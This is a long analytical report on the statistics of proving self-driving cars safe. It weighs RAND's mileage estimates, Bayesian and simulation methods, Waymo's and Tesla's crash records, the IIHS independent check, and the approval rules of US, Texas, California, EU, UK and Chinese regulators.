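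Software updates are frequent enough to make this a practical problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found three software versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, even the simplest test, which requires 275 million miles, would take about 16 months, so no version would complete it if the count restarted with each update.

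Starting from zero after every update seems too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a Bayesian method that gives earlier evidence some weight. It starts with what the engineers believe before the road test and updates that belief with each failure-free mile. The method is conservative because the engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and it makes the least favourable assumption about the rest.

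In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the engineers are 90% sure that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple, well-verified monitor can stop it. The method treats the remaining 10% as the chance that the car is slightly worse than the human average, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour. A bad car is less likely to keep a clean record, so the odds improve with distance, reaching 19 to 1, or 95%, after 69 million miles without a death. Engineers who are only 10% sure start at 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles. RAND's 275 million lies between the two. The method can also give a much longer distance than RAND's. The optimistic engineers need 79 billion miles to show that the car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, about the number expected over RAND's 5 billion miles.

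Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company updates the software. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, they need about 19 million more miles. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed, because no number of clean miles by the old version can remove the 20% doubt about the new one. The same calculation applies when a company takes unchanged software to a new city.

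Human crash rates vary by location, so the choice of baseline affects how safe a car appears. Waymo's public safety data put the rate at which human drivers are in crashes with injuries at 2.03 per million miles on the streets it uses in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. A car that matched the Phoenix rate in Phoenix would appear 72% safer than a human if someone compared it with the San Francisco figure. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing miles in easy conditions with an average that includes hard ones. Safety is even harder to show for "worldwide" approval. If ten countries each wanted an equal share of the 6 billion miles on their own roads, each would have six or seven deaths at the American rate, too few for a useful estimate.

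The human death rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock noted that it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. It then rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). That 23% increase is larger than the 20% difference that RAND estimated would take 11 billion miles to detect. The average also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding them would lower the human rate and increase the test miles required.

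Deaths are also not fully independent, because one crash can kill several people and a software flaw is present in every car in the fleet. If deaths always came in pairs, the last two distances in the table's deaths column would double.

Even an accurate count of failures can mislead if it lacks detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in the car's next action. It can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They showed that when a log records failures without their type, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Companies publish roughly a total of miles and crashes, which is even less detailed than such a log.

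Most of these objections make the required distance longer or less certain, so they strengthen RAND's conclusion that road miles alone are not enough. No number of miles can answer Koopman's last objection, which is that safety involves more than the average rate. He argues that people will reasonably object to a car that drives negligently or shifts risk from one group to another, even if it lowers the total.

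### Less serious crashes as a substitute for deaths

The most common way around the rarity of deaths is to count more frequent events. Waymo's safety data cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. One would expect only 2.4 deaths over that distance at the average American rate, so Waymo does not compare deaths separately. It groups them with serious injuries, and also counts crashes with any injury and crashes in which an airbag inflated.

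Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo had about 3, or 94% fewer. It also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, about 155 compared with 860 for human drivers. The human injury figure is adjusted upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 73%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can download the list of crashes.

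The miles driven in a single city can be too few to show that driving software reduces serious-injury crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo drove more than 5.4 million miles without such a crash, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. Drivers of average safety would still have a 30% chance of matching that record. The reductions there in airbag and injury crashes, 94% and 86%, are statistically significant.

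Using injuries to draw conclusions about deaths also requires assuming that the software changes both in about the same proportion. The types of crash that remain give some reason to doubt this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, it makes up a smaller share of what is left. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

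This shift probably means that the injury figures understate the reduction in deaths, since rear-end crashes on city streets are seldom fatal. But software can fail in ways that people rarely do. In 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo's, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. A few failures of that kind could add deaths without visibly changing the number of injuries. The combined figure for deaths and serious injuries is the best safeguard against misjudging deaths from injuries alone, and it is now large enough to be persuasive for the city streets where Waymo operates.

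Near misses are even more frequent. In extreme value analysis, the tester records how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fits a curve to the closest encounters, and extends it to a distance of zero. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which this method needed much less driving than the usual test to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. The results were sensitive to how the researchers measured closeness, and there are no agreed rules for choosing the measure.

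### Track tests and simulation

Testers can create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a two-part test that an outside body could run without access to the software. One part resembles a driving licence test with a fixed list of skills. The other simulates whole trips to find dangers that nobody thought to put on the list. They cite a finding that more than 90% of self-driving crashes happen in ordinary conditions, so a test of only bizarre situations would leave out the conditions in which most crashes happen.

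Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They chose 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and graded each test case by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers in the same situation. The car attempted every case three times and failed the skill if it collided even once.

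Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It handled traffic lights and pedestrians on crossings without a collision, but when a pedestrian crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of cases. It also failed the unprotected left turn, where it collided in fewer than 3% of cases.

For the simulated trips, the researchers first built a model of normal traffic, which produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's real crash data. In such traffic, a good driver would crash only once in hundreds of thousands of simulated miles. The researchers used importance sampling, which makes dangerous behaviour more frequent and corrects for it afterwards. For example, if a reckless cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters in reality, the simulation could produce it once in 10 and count each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash. This gives a correct estimate of the crash rate much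 sooner.

After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults in the software. In one case, the car replanned its path around another vehicle entering a roundabout and then stayed stuck. The researchers reported this fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection to let another driver pass because it assumed that driver would run a red light.

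The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the real track, running FSD version 12.5.5, which is now several versions old. The car faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, and it passed all ten cases. By RAND's formula, ten passes in ten trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in situations like these is at most 26%. Liu and colleagues fairly describe this part as a demonstration that the method works on a commercial car.

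The result for Autoware is convincing because the software is so far below human level. Showing that a car is safe would depend much more on the simulator's accuracy. The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so they tested its decisions but not its perception. They name this as one of the two main gaps between simulation and reality, along with the difficulty of imitating human behaviour over long periods. A simulator with these gaps might miss a fault that causes one death in 100 million miles, however long it runs.

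Developers also test new software on recordings of real drives. Betschinske and colleagues consider this useful when only the software has changed. If a camera moves or its resolution changes, the old recordings no longer match what the camera would capture, and developers need to record new drives. Betschinske and colleagues also found no accepted way to convert a number of tested scenarios into miles, or to decide how many scenarios are enough.

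### Dividing up the risk, and the safety case

A developer can shorten the required distance by proving a weaker claim than that the car rarely kills anyone. ISO 21448, the standard for errors that occur while all the hardware works, includes a worked example for automatic emergency braking. It calculates the required distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate of harm and α is the accepted probability that an unsafe system passes. For rare events, this is the same as RAND's formula for failure-free miles. The example uses a confidence level of only 67%, which would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to about 100 million. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level, so developers have to choose and defend their own.

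The standard also allows developers to break a harm into steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that when a car brakes for no reason, another vehicle is close behind one time in 5, and that vehicle's driver fails to stop in time one time in 20. Only one false braking in 100 then ends in a collision. The acceptable rate of false braking is therefore 100 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the developer can test for it in a hundredth of the distance. The method is weakest in its two fractions, because they may come from older cars and because a car that drives itself continuously influences how often someone is close behind it.

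Redundancy can reduce the required test distance even more. If two channels each miss a hazard once in 10,000 miles, independently of each other, both will miss in the same mile only once in 100 million. The developer could then test each channel over about 30,000 miles instead of testing the whole car over 300 million. But the channels may tend to miss the same hazards, and ruling that out could take as much driving as this method avoids. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance, including most of those above, and found that none could fully replace road testing.

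Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out how to examine such an argument for a self-driving car. Much of the argument's content comes from ISO 21448, which requires developers to test for both known and unknown dangerous scenarios and to keep monitoring the cars after release. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for parts that use artificial intelligence.

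A safety case does not depend on a single enormous mileage figure, but it relies on judgement instead of calculation. For example, a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggests that about as much test driving "seems appropriate" for conditional automation as for the best partial automation. Betschinske and colleagues point out that calculating the distance in the same way for both would give an infeasible figure for the more automated system. The draft must therefore be relying on other evidence to make up the difference, and someone has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

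Liu and colleagues object that these standards concentrate on the vehicle and its faults, and neglect how it behaves among other road users. That seems more a criticism of what developers put into safety cases than of safety cases themselves, since a developer could include the Michigan test results in one. The company making the safety case also usually wants to sell the car, and an outside test would reduce that weakness.

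A safety case can include a plan for releasing the car in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe how a company can start with a small fleet and use its safe miles to justify a larger one. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot studies, and rules that change as evidence comes in. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year, so even at ten times the human death rate it would be expected to cause two or three deaths a year before anyone stopped it. But a fleet with the human death rate and one ten times safer would both probably have no deaths in their first year, so the decision to expand would have to depend on injuries, near misses and simulation.

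## What supervised miles show about driving without supervision

RAND's distances apply to software that drives alone, whereas Tesla's customers collect miles with a human ready to brake or steer. They have collected far more than Musk asked for in 2016. On 4 May 2026, the total on Tesla's safety page passed 10 billion miles driven with FSD (Supervised) engaged, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). Musk had said in January that safe unsupervised driving would require that many miles, but owners still have to watch the road.

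Musk's figure of 10 billion miles was a guess at how much experience a neural network needs to learn from, whereas the 2016 figure of 6 billion was a guess at what regulators would want to see. Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* reports him saying that the software needs that much "training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) adds that he was talking about Nvidia's self-driving plans and how far behind Tesla a newcomer would be. A network can learn from 10 billion miles and still drive badly, so reaching the total does not prove that it is safe.

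Tesla hasn't treated its 10 billion supervised miles as proof either. On the July 2026 earnings call, according to AllMind's transcript, Musk said the company was expanding its taxi service as fast as it could without hurting anyone, and that avoiding injuries was the constraint. Tesla would have had much less reason to expand cautiously if the supervised miles had settled how the cars behave alone.

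### What an intervention hides

A supervised mile measures the car and the human together. Let s be the crash rate of the two together, i the number of interventions per mile, and p the share of interventions that prevented a crash. Without the human, the car would crash at a rate of roughly

u = s + i × p

Electrek quotes Tesla's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), against Tesla's estimate of one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Leaving aside whether that comparison is fair, suppose both figures are right and drivers intervene once every 1,000 miles, a rate invented for illustration. Drivers using FSD (Supervised) would then intervene about 5,300 times for each major collision.

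The same excellent supervised record could come from a car that would be much safer or much more dangerous than the average driver without supervision, depending on how many interventions prevented a major collision. If one in 10,000 did, the car alone would have a major collision every 3.5 million miles, about a fifth as often as the average driver. If one in 100 did, it would have a major collision every 98,000 miles, nearly seven times as often as the average driver. It would match the average driver at about one in 750.

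Measuring p is difficult because nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. The usual method is to replay the car's recording in a simulator, let the software keep driving, and see whether the car hits anything. The result depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. At one intervention per 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 29 million miles a day would give Tesla 29,000 cases to study daily, but the simulations would have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly predicted a collision for one in every 500 harmless interventions, a safe car would look worse than the average driver.

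Outsiders don't have the data to do the calculation. NHTSA's reporting order, the source of most public data on these systems, covers crashes rather than interventions. California has long collected intervention reports from companies that test self-driving cars, but has given them considerable room to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. An owner who takes over from FSD might be avoiding a cyclist, correcting a wrong turn or just getting impatient.

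Drivers also choose when to use the system. Carscoops reported that a little over 3.7 billion of the first 10.03 billion supervised miles were in cities, so more than 60% were on roads that are mostly simpler. A cautious owner may switch the system off before a confusing junction or in heavy rain. Those miles aren't counted in the total, and any mistakes the software would have made there aren't recorded as interventions. A driverless taxi has to handle the junction itself or avoid it.

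Tesla's comparison with manually driven Teslas doesn't show how the system would drive without supervision, because a human is at the wheel in both groups. Tesla calls it "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup", and it does have the advantage of using the same fleet and recording equipment for both.

### Old miles and new software

Tesla began distributing version 15 of FSD on 21 November, so customers drove all of the first 10 billion miles with older software. Even if every car had received the new version that day, the fleet would have driven only about 400 million miles with it in the next two weeks at the pace of late April. Anyone using the older miles to assess version 15 has to decide how much they still count.

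Insurers face the same problem when they price coverage for a driverless fleet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats each software release as a sudden change in what is being insured. Its statistical model includes separate effects for the city, the software version and the combination of the two, because software trained mostly on Phoenix's wide streets might do worse on San Francisco's tighter grid.

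The model then calculates how much weight to give a city's own crash record. At a weight of 1, the insurer should use only that record, and at 0, only the average of all cities. With 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, the weights were between 0.12 and 0.46. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but even with such a large driverless record, each city's estimate depended more on the average than on its own crashes. Tesla's supervised miles would need a further adjustment for the removal of the human driver, and nobody outside the company has the data to make it.

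### Whether selling partial autonomy brings full autonomy sooner

The case for using fleet miles as training data is stronger than the case for using them as evidence about unsupervised driving. The argument for early release to collect this data is based on rare events, scale and revenue.

Tesla's supervised fleet would encounter an event that occurs once in 10 million miles, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry at a junction, about three times a day. Waymo, at somewhat over 4 million miles a week, would encounter it every two or three weeks, and RAND's hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars about twice a year. Tesla can have its cars save recordings of such events, add them to the training set and check whether the next version can handle them. Its fleet also drives in every American state, while a taxi company collects data only in the cities where it operates.

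Cars can record rare events, such as a mattress in the road, without driving themselves, which weakens the case for supervised miles as a source of data. Tesla says its American customers manually drive over 30 billion miles a year. The supervised fleet covers about 10 billion miles a year worldwide, at 29 million a day. Engineers can also run new software in a manually driven car without letting it control the car, and compare its choices with the driver's, which the industry calls shadow mode. So Tesla could have collected most of its rare events without selling partial autonomy.

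Supervised driving shows what happens when the software's small errors build up and the car gets into positions that a good driver would never have reached. Interventions then mark where the software went wrong. Shadow mode can't show this because the software only watches, and the human's choices determine what happens next. Trained test drivers can also provide this valuable data, in smaller quantities and with less risk to the public.

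Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, and over three-quarters of the new cars it delivered in North America included one, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华"*. In the same quarter Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development, up 69%. Without revenue from supervised driving, a company that lacks a rich parent might not be able to finance driverless cars. That revenue also gives Tesla a reason to keep selling supervised driving. Musk's pay package, as Kothari describes it, includes targets of 10 million FSD subscriptions and a million robotaxis.

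Waymo is a counterexample because it reached driverless service without selling driver assistance. Google had dropped that idea after early tests with employees. Waymo's first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads took ten years, and the next 10 million took about one. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when its total was around 20 million miles, or one five-hundredth of Tesla's 10 billion. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

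Billions of customer miles are therefore not necessary for driverless operation, at least in mapped parts of a few cities with lidar on the car. They may still help a car drive everywhere, which is Tesla's goal. Kothari notes that Tesla's taxi service has grown faster from its start than Waymo's did. But Tesla started five years later, with better chips and better methods for training neural networks, so its fleet's miles may explain only part of that growth. For now, the claim that partial autonomy brings full autonomy sooner is plausible but unproven. Tesla had been selling supervised driving for a decade when its first driverless taxis appeared, and by then Waymo's had been carrying passengers for years.

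### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's newest data release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, 51 million more than the release to March. A Waymo car can still request advice from a remote worker about a confusing scene, but nobody on board can brake for it, so these miles come much closer than supervised miles do to measuring how the car drives on its own.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
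| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are so few that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The reduction in serious crashes could therefore be as low as 85% or as high as 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the report.

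Waymo calculates how often human drivers would have crashed from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where it has driven few miles so far. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The allowance for unreported crashes doesn't cover airbag or serious-injury crashes, so the human crash rates in those rows are probably slightly too low.

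Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. Dividing crashes by total miles would make the taxi look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

The comparison has gaps. The traffic data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, though late-night driving is more dangerous, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also object that the comparison covers only urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Excluding the old cars makes little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims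 than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. There is no reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### An independent check

Waymo did this analysis itself, so outside studies matter. The most useful is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It used crash reports that operators of driverless and test vehicles filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents on private land, crashes during manual driving and events that weren't crashes, which left 736 reports.

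Many of these crashes were trivial, since the rules then required a report for almost any contact. The three researchers read every account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the crash. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Injury crashes were 81% fewer. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The study found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but it included only three such crashes.

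Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. By Waymo's own figures, the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco was 90%. The two studies count different crashes over different years, which explains part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from their benchmarks for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes.

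Waymo's choice of benchmark seems closer to the streets its taxis use, but it is uncomfortable that the benchmark can change fivefold. A rough test is to take the figure least favourable to Waymo from each side. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles across all its cities, which is still 55% lower than the unadjusted IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers. It's hard to find a reasonable comparison in which Waymo does worse than human drivers overall, although the size of the reduction depends a good deal on the method.

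Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was in the taxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found injuries in 28% of the more serious crashes of driverless vehicles, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless vehicles was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They can't explain the drop in airbag crashes, because airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied.

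The same paper found a more general weakness in the federal data: operators write the accounts of their own crashes. A language model that read these accounts recognised only 7 of the 26 cases in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. Human readers may be less easily swayed, but they worked from the same accounts.

Teoh and colleagues' figures for human drivers imply 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on such streets. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts as two involvements. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, Waymo would need to have been in no more than one. Waymo doesn't publish its number of fatal crashes separately, but even if all three of its serious crashes were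 fatal, that would be half the expected number, and the difference could easily be luck.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, then simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

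None of this transfers to another company. Cruise also ran driverless taxis, and Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving them, 32 in San Francisco, that were or may have been worth reporting to the police. But Cruise didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's record isn't perfect either. The US National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

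### Tesla's taxis

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's taxis by the company's July 2026 earnings call, but only 380,000 of those miles were without a safety monitor in the car. On 3 September Tesla announced that the service had passed 1 million unsupervised miles. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) attributes the increase largely to Tesla removing monitors from most cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of September the unsupervised total was nearly 2 million.

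It is less clear whether the 10 million "autonomous" miles Tesla claimed in December include supervised miles. The driverless total grew by about 17% a week from July to early September and by about 20% a week for the rest of that month. Another nine weeks at 20% would take it from 2 million to about 10 million by 2 December, so the figure could be driverless miles alone. It could also be a combined total, since the Bay Area service had already covered more than a million miles with someone in the driver's seat by October 2025, according to Electrek.

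The table uses the IIHS rates for human drivers on city streets to illustrate what such distances can show. It gives the number of crashes expected from a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers, and the chance that the fleet would have none.

| Driverless miles | Injury crashes expected | Chance of none | Fatal crashes expected | Chance of none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 380,000 (Tesla, July) | 0.6 | 57% | 0.008 | 99% |
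| 1 million (Tesla, September) | 1.5 | 23% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 2 million (Tesla, October) | 3 | 5% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 10 million (Tesla, December, if all driverless) | 15 | Under 1 in a million | 0.2 | 80% |
| 271.3 million (Waymo, June) | 404 | Practically zero | 6 | 0.3% |

In July, Tesla's head of AI said the first 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" included every injury, average human drivers would more likely than not have had the same result over the same distance.

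Over ten million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 15 injury crashes. If the taxis had eight or fewer, that would show at 95% confidence that they injure people less often than human drivers do. Tesla may already have enough miles to demonstrate a large safety benefit for injuries. It has far too few to demonstrate one for deaths, which would take about 136 million miles even if no one died.

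To make the injury comparison, an outsider needs the driverless miles for each city and the crashes that happened during those miles. Tesla has to report crashes to NHTSA, but no rule requires it to publish mileage, and in September James found neither a breakdown by city nor detailed safety data. The Cybercab has carried passengers in Austin since 3 September and has since started in Dallas. It should have a separate record because its brakes and steering differ from the Model Y's. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised operation listed separately.

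The available crash figures are worrying but hard to interpret. Electrek counted 14 crashes in federal reports over roughly 800,000 miles in Austin up to February 2026, and estimated the crash rate at about four times that of human drivers. Most of those miles can't have been driverless, since the whole service had only 380,000 driverless miles by July. The crashes therefore happened largely with a monitor on board, whose presence should have made them rarer.

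On the other hand, many reported crashes are very minor. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, there would be about three, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. But NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just as Tesla's service began, so a smaller share of Tesla's crashes is likely to be trivial. The true rate is probably between one and five times the human rate, and that range is too wide to justify either Tesla's confidence or its critics' alarm.

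Besides questioning the Cybercab's certification, NHTSA opened a review on 9 October of a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation. The cars' speed logs could show whether the allegation is true, but a clean crash record wouldn't, because a taxi can speed past schools for a long time before it hits a child.

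## What regulators require before a car may drive without a human

Musk's third premise was that regulators would approve self-driving late even if the software was "far better than the average human driver". He expected "a significant time gap, varying widely by jurisdiction", and about 6 billion miles of driving before worldwide approval. No major regulator has adopted anything close to that figure. California is the only American state with a mileage requirement, which is 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. Other authorities rely mostly on documents, tests and their own judgement, and in much of the United States no authority examines the driving software before release.

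| System | Who decides | Main test | Threshold in miles or human safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, federal | The maker, with checks by NHTSA afterwards | Standards for the vehicle's equipment | None |
| Texas | State motor vehicle department, on the company's own statements | The car can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure | None |
| California | State motor vehicle department, plus a utilities commission for taxis | No "unreasonable risk" | 50,000 test miles per stage |
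| UN Regulation 157 (conditional automation) | National approval authority | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | A model of a careful driver's reactions |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | National approval authority, then whoever controls the roads | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | Indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours |
| Great Britain | Transport Secretary | Safety of a "careful and competent" human driver or better | At least equal, with no number |
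| China (conditional automation) | National ministries, model by model | Testing and a safety assessment, then use in a pilot city | No multiple of human safety |

### Federal law and the Cybercab

American federal law regulates the vehicle much more than the driving. NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicle meets them and can then sell it. NHTSA can investigate a doubtful declaration and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. None of these standards tests whether software can drive. Tesla's Model Y has the required wheel, pedals and mirrors, so Tesla needed no federal permission to run it as a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

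A car without those controls doesn't meet the brake standard, which Rivers notes requires a foot control. A maker that can't comply may apply for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to WardsAuto. The applicant must show, with test results, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, tried both self-certification and an exemption. According to Gear Live (2026), it certified its taxi, which has no steering wheel, in July 2022, and NHTSA began investigating in March 2023. Zoox later agreed to stop claiming that the vehicle met the standards and applied for an exemption instead. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

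No regulator cleared the Cybercab. Tesla began carrying passengers in it in Austin on 3 September 2026, and told NHTSA that it had certified the cars under every applicable standard. The agency opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. One question in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the car. Regulators open such investigations only when they suspect a violation, according to Fortune (2026).

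Tesla may have a reasonable legal argument, since a rule about a driver's foot makes little sense for a car with no driver. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) suggests that the fine print of the Zoox decision would encourage Tesla to skip the application. NHTSA is rewriting its rules, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, in eight separate proceedings, but it insists that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes Tesla and the government as sharing a goal but perhaps disagreeing about the pace.

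The investigation has not kept the cars off the road. Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its registration list in late November, though riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). Tesla also opened sales to selected customers in mid-November (AFP, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). If NHTSA eventually rejects the certification, it will have to deal with a large fleet already in service.

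### Texas and California

For years Texas let companies run driverless cars without a state permit. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, now requires authorisation for commercial service, and the state began enforcing it in May 2026. To be authorised, a company must declare that its cars can obey traffic law, record data, comply with federal standards and reach a minimal risk condition if the automation fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. Texas can suspend a company that endangers the public, but it doesn't test the software before authorising service. Compliance with federal standards also starts with the maker's own declaration, so regulators at both levels rely heavily on what Tesla says about its cars.

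California has three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, most companies must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Heavy lorries need ten times as many at each stage. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, requires only the miles with a driver for a car with conditional automation, because someone will always be in the driver's seat.

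These distances are very short by RAND's standards. A driver of average safety would have a more than 99.9% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone, and about a 91% chance of completing them without a reported crash. A perfect record over that distance shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than once in about 17,000 miles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, similarly objects that California has kept a mileage requirement despite research showing that such numbers prove little.

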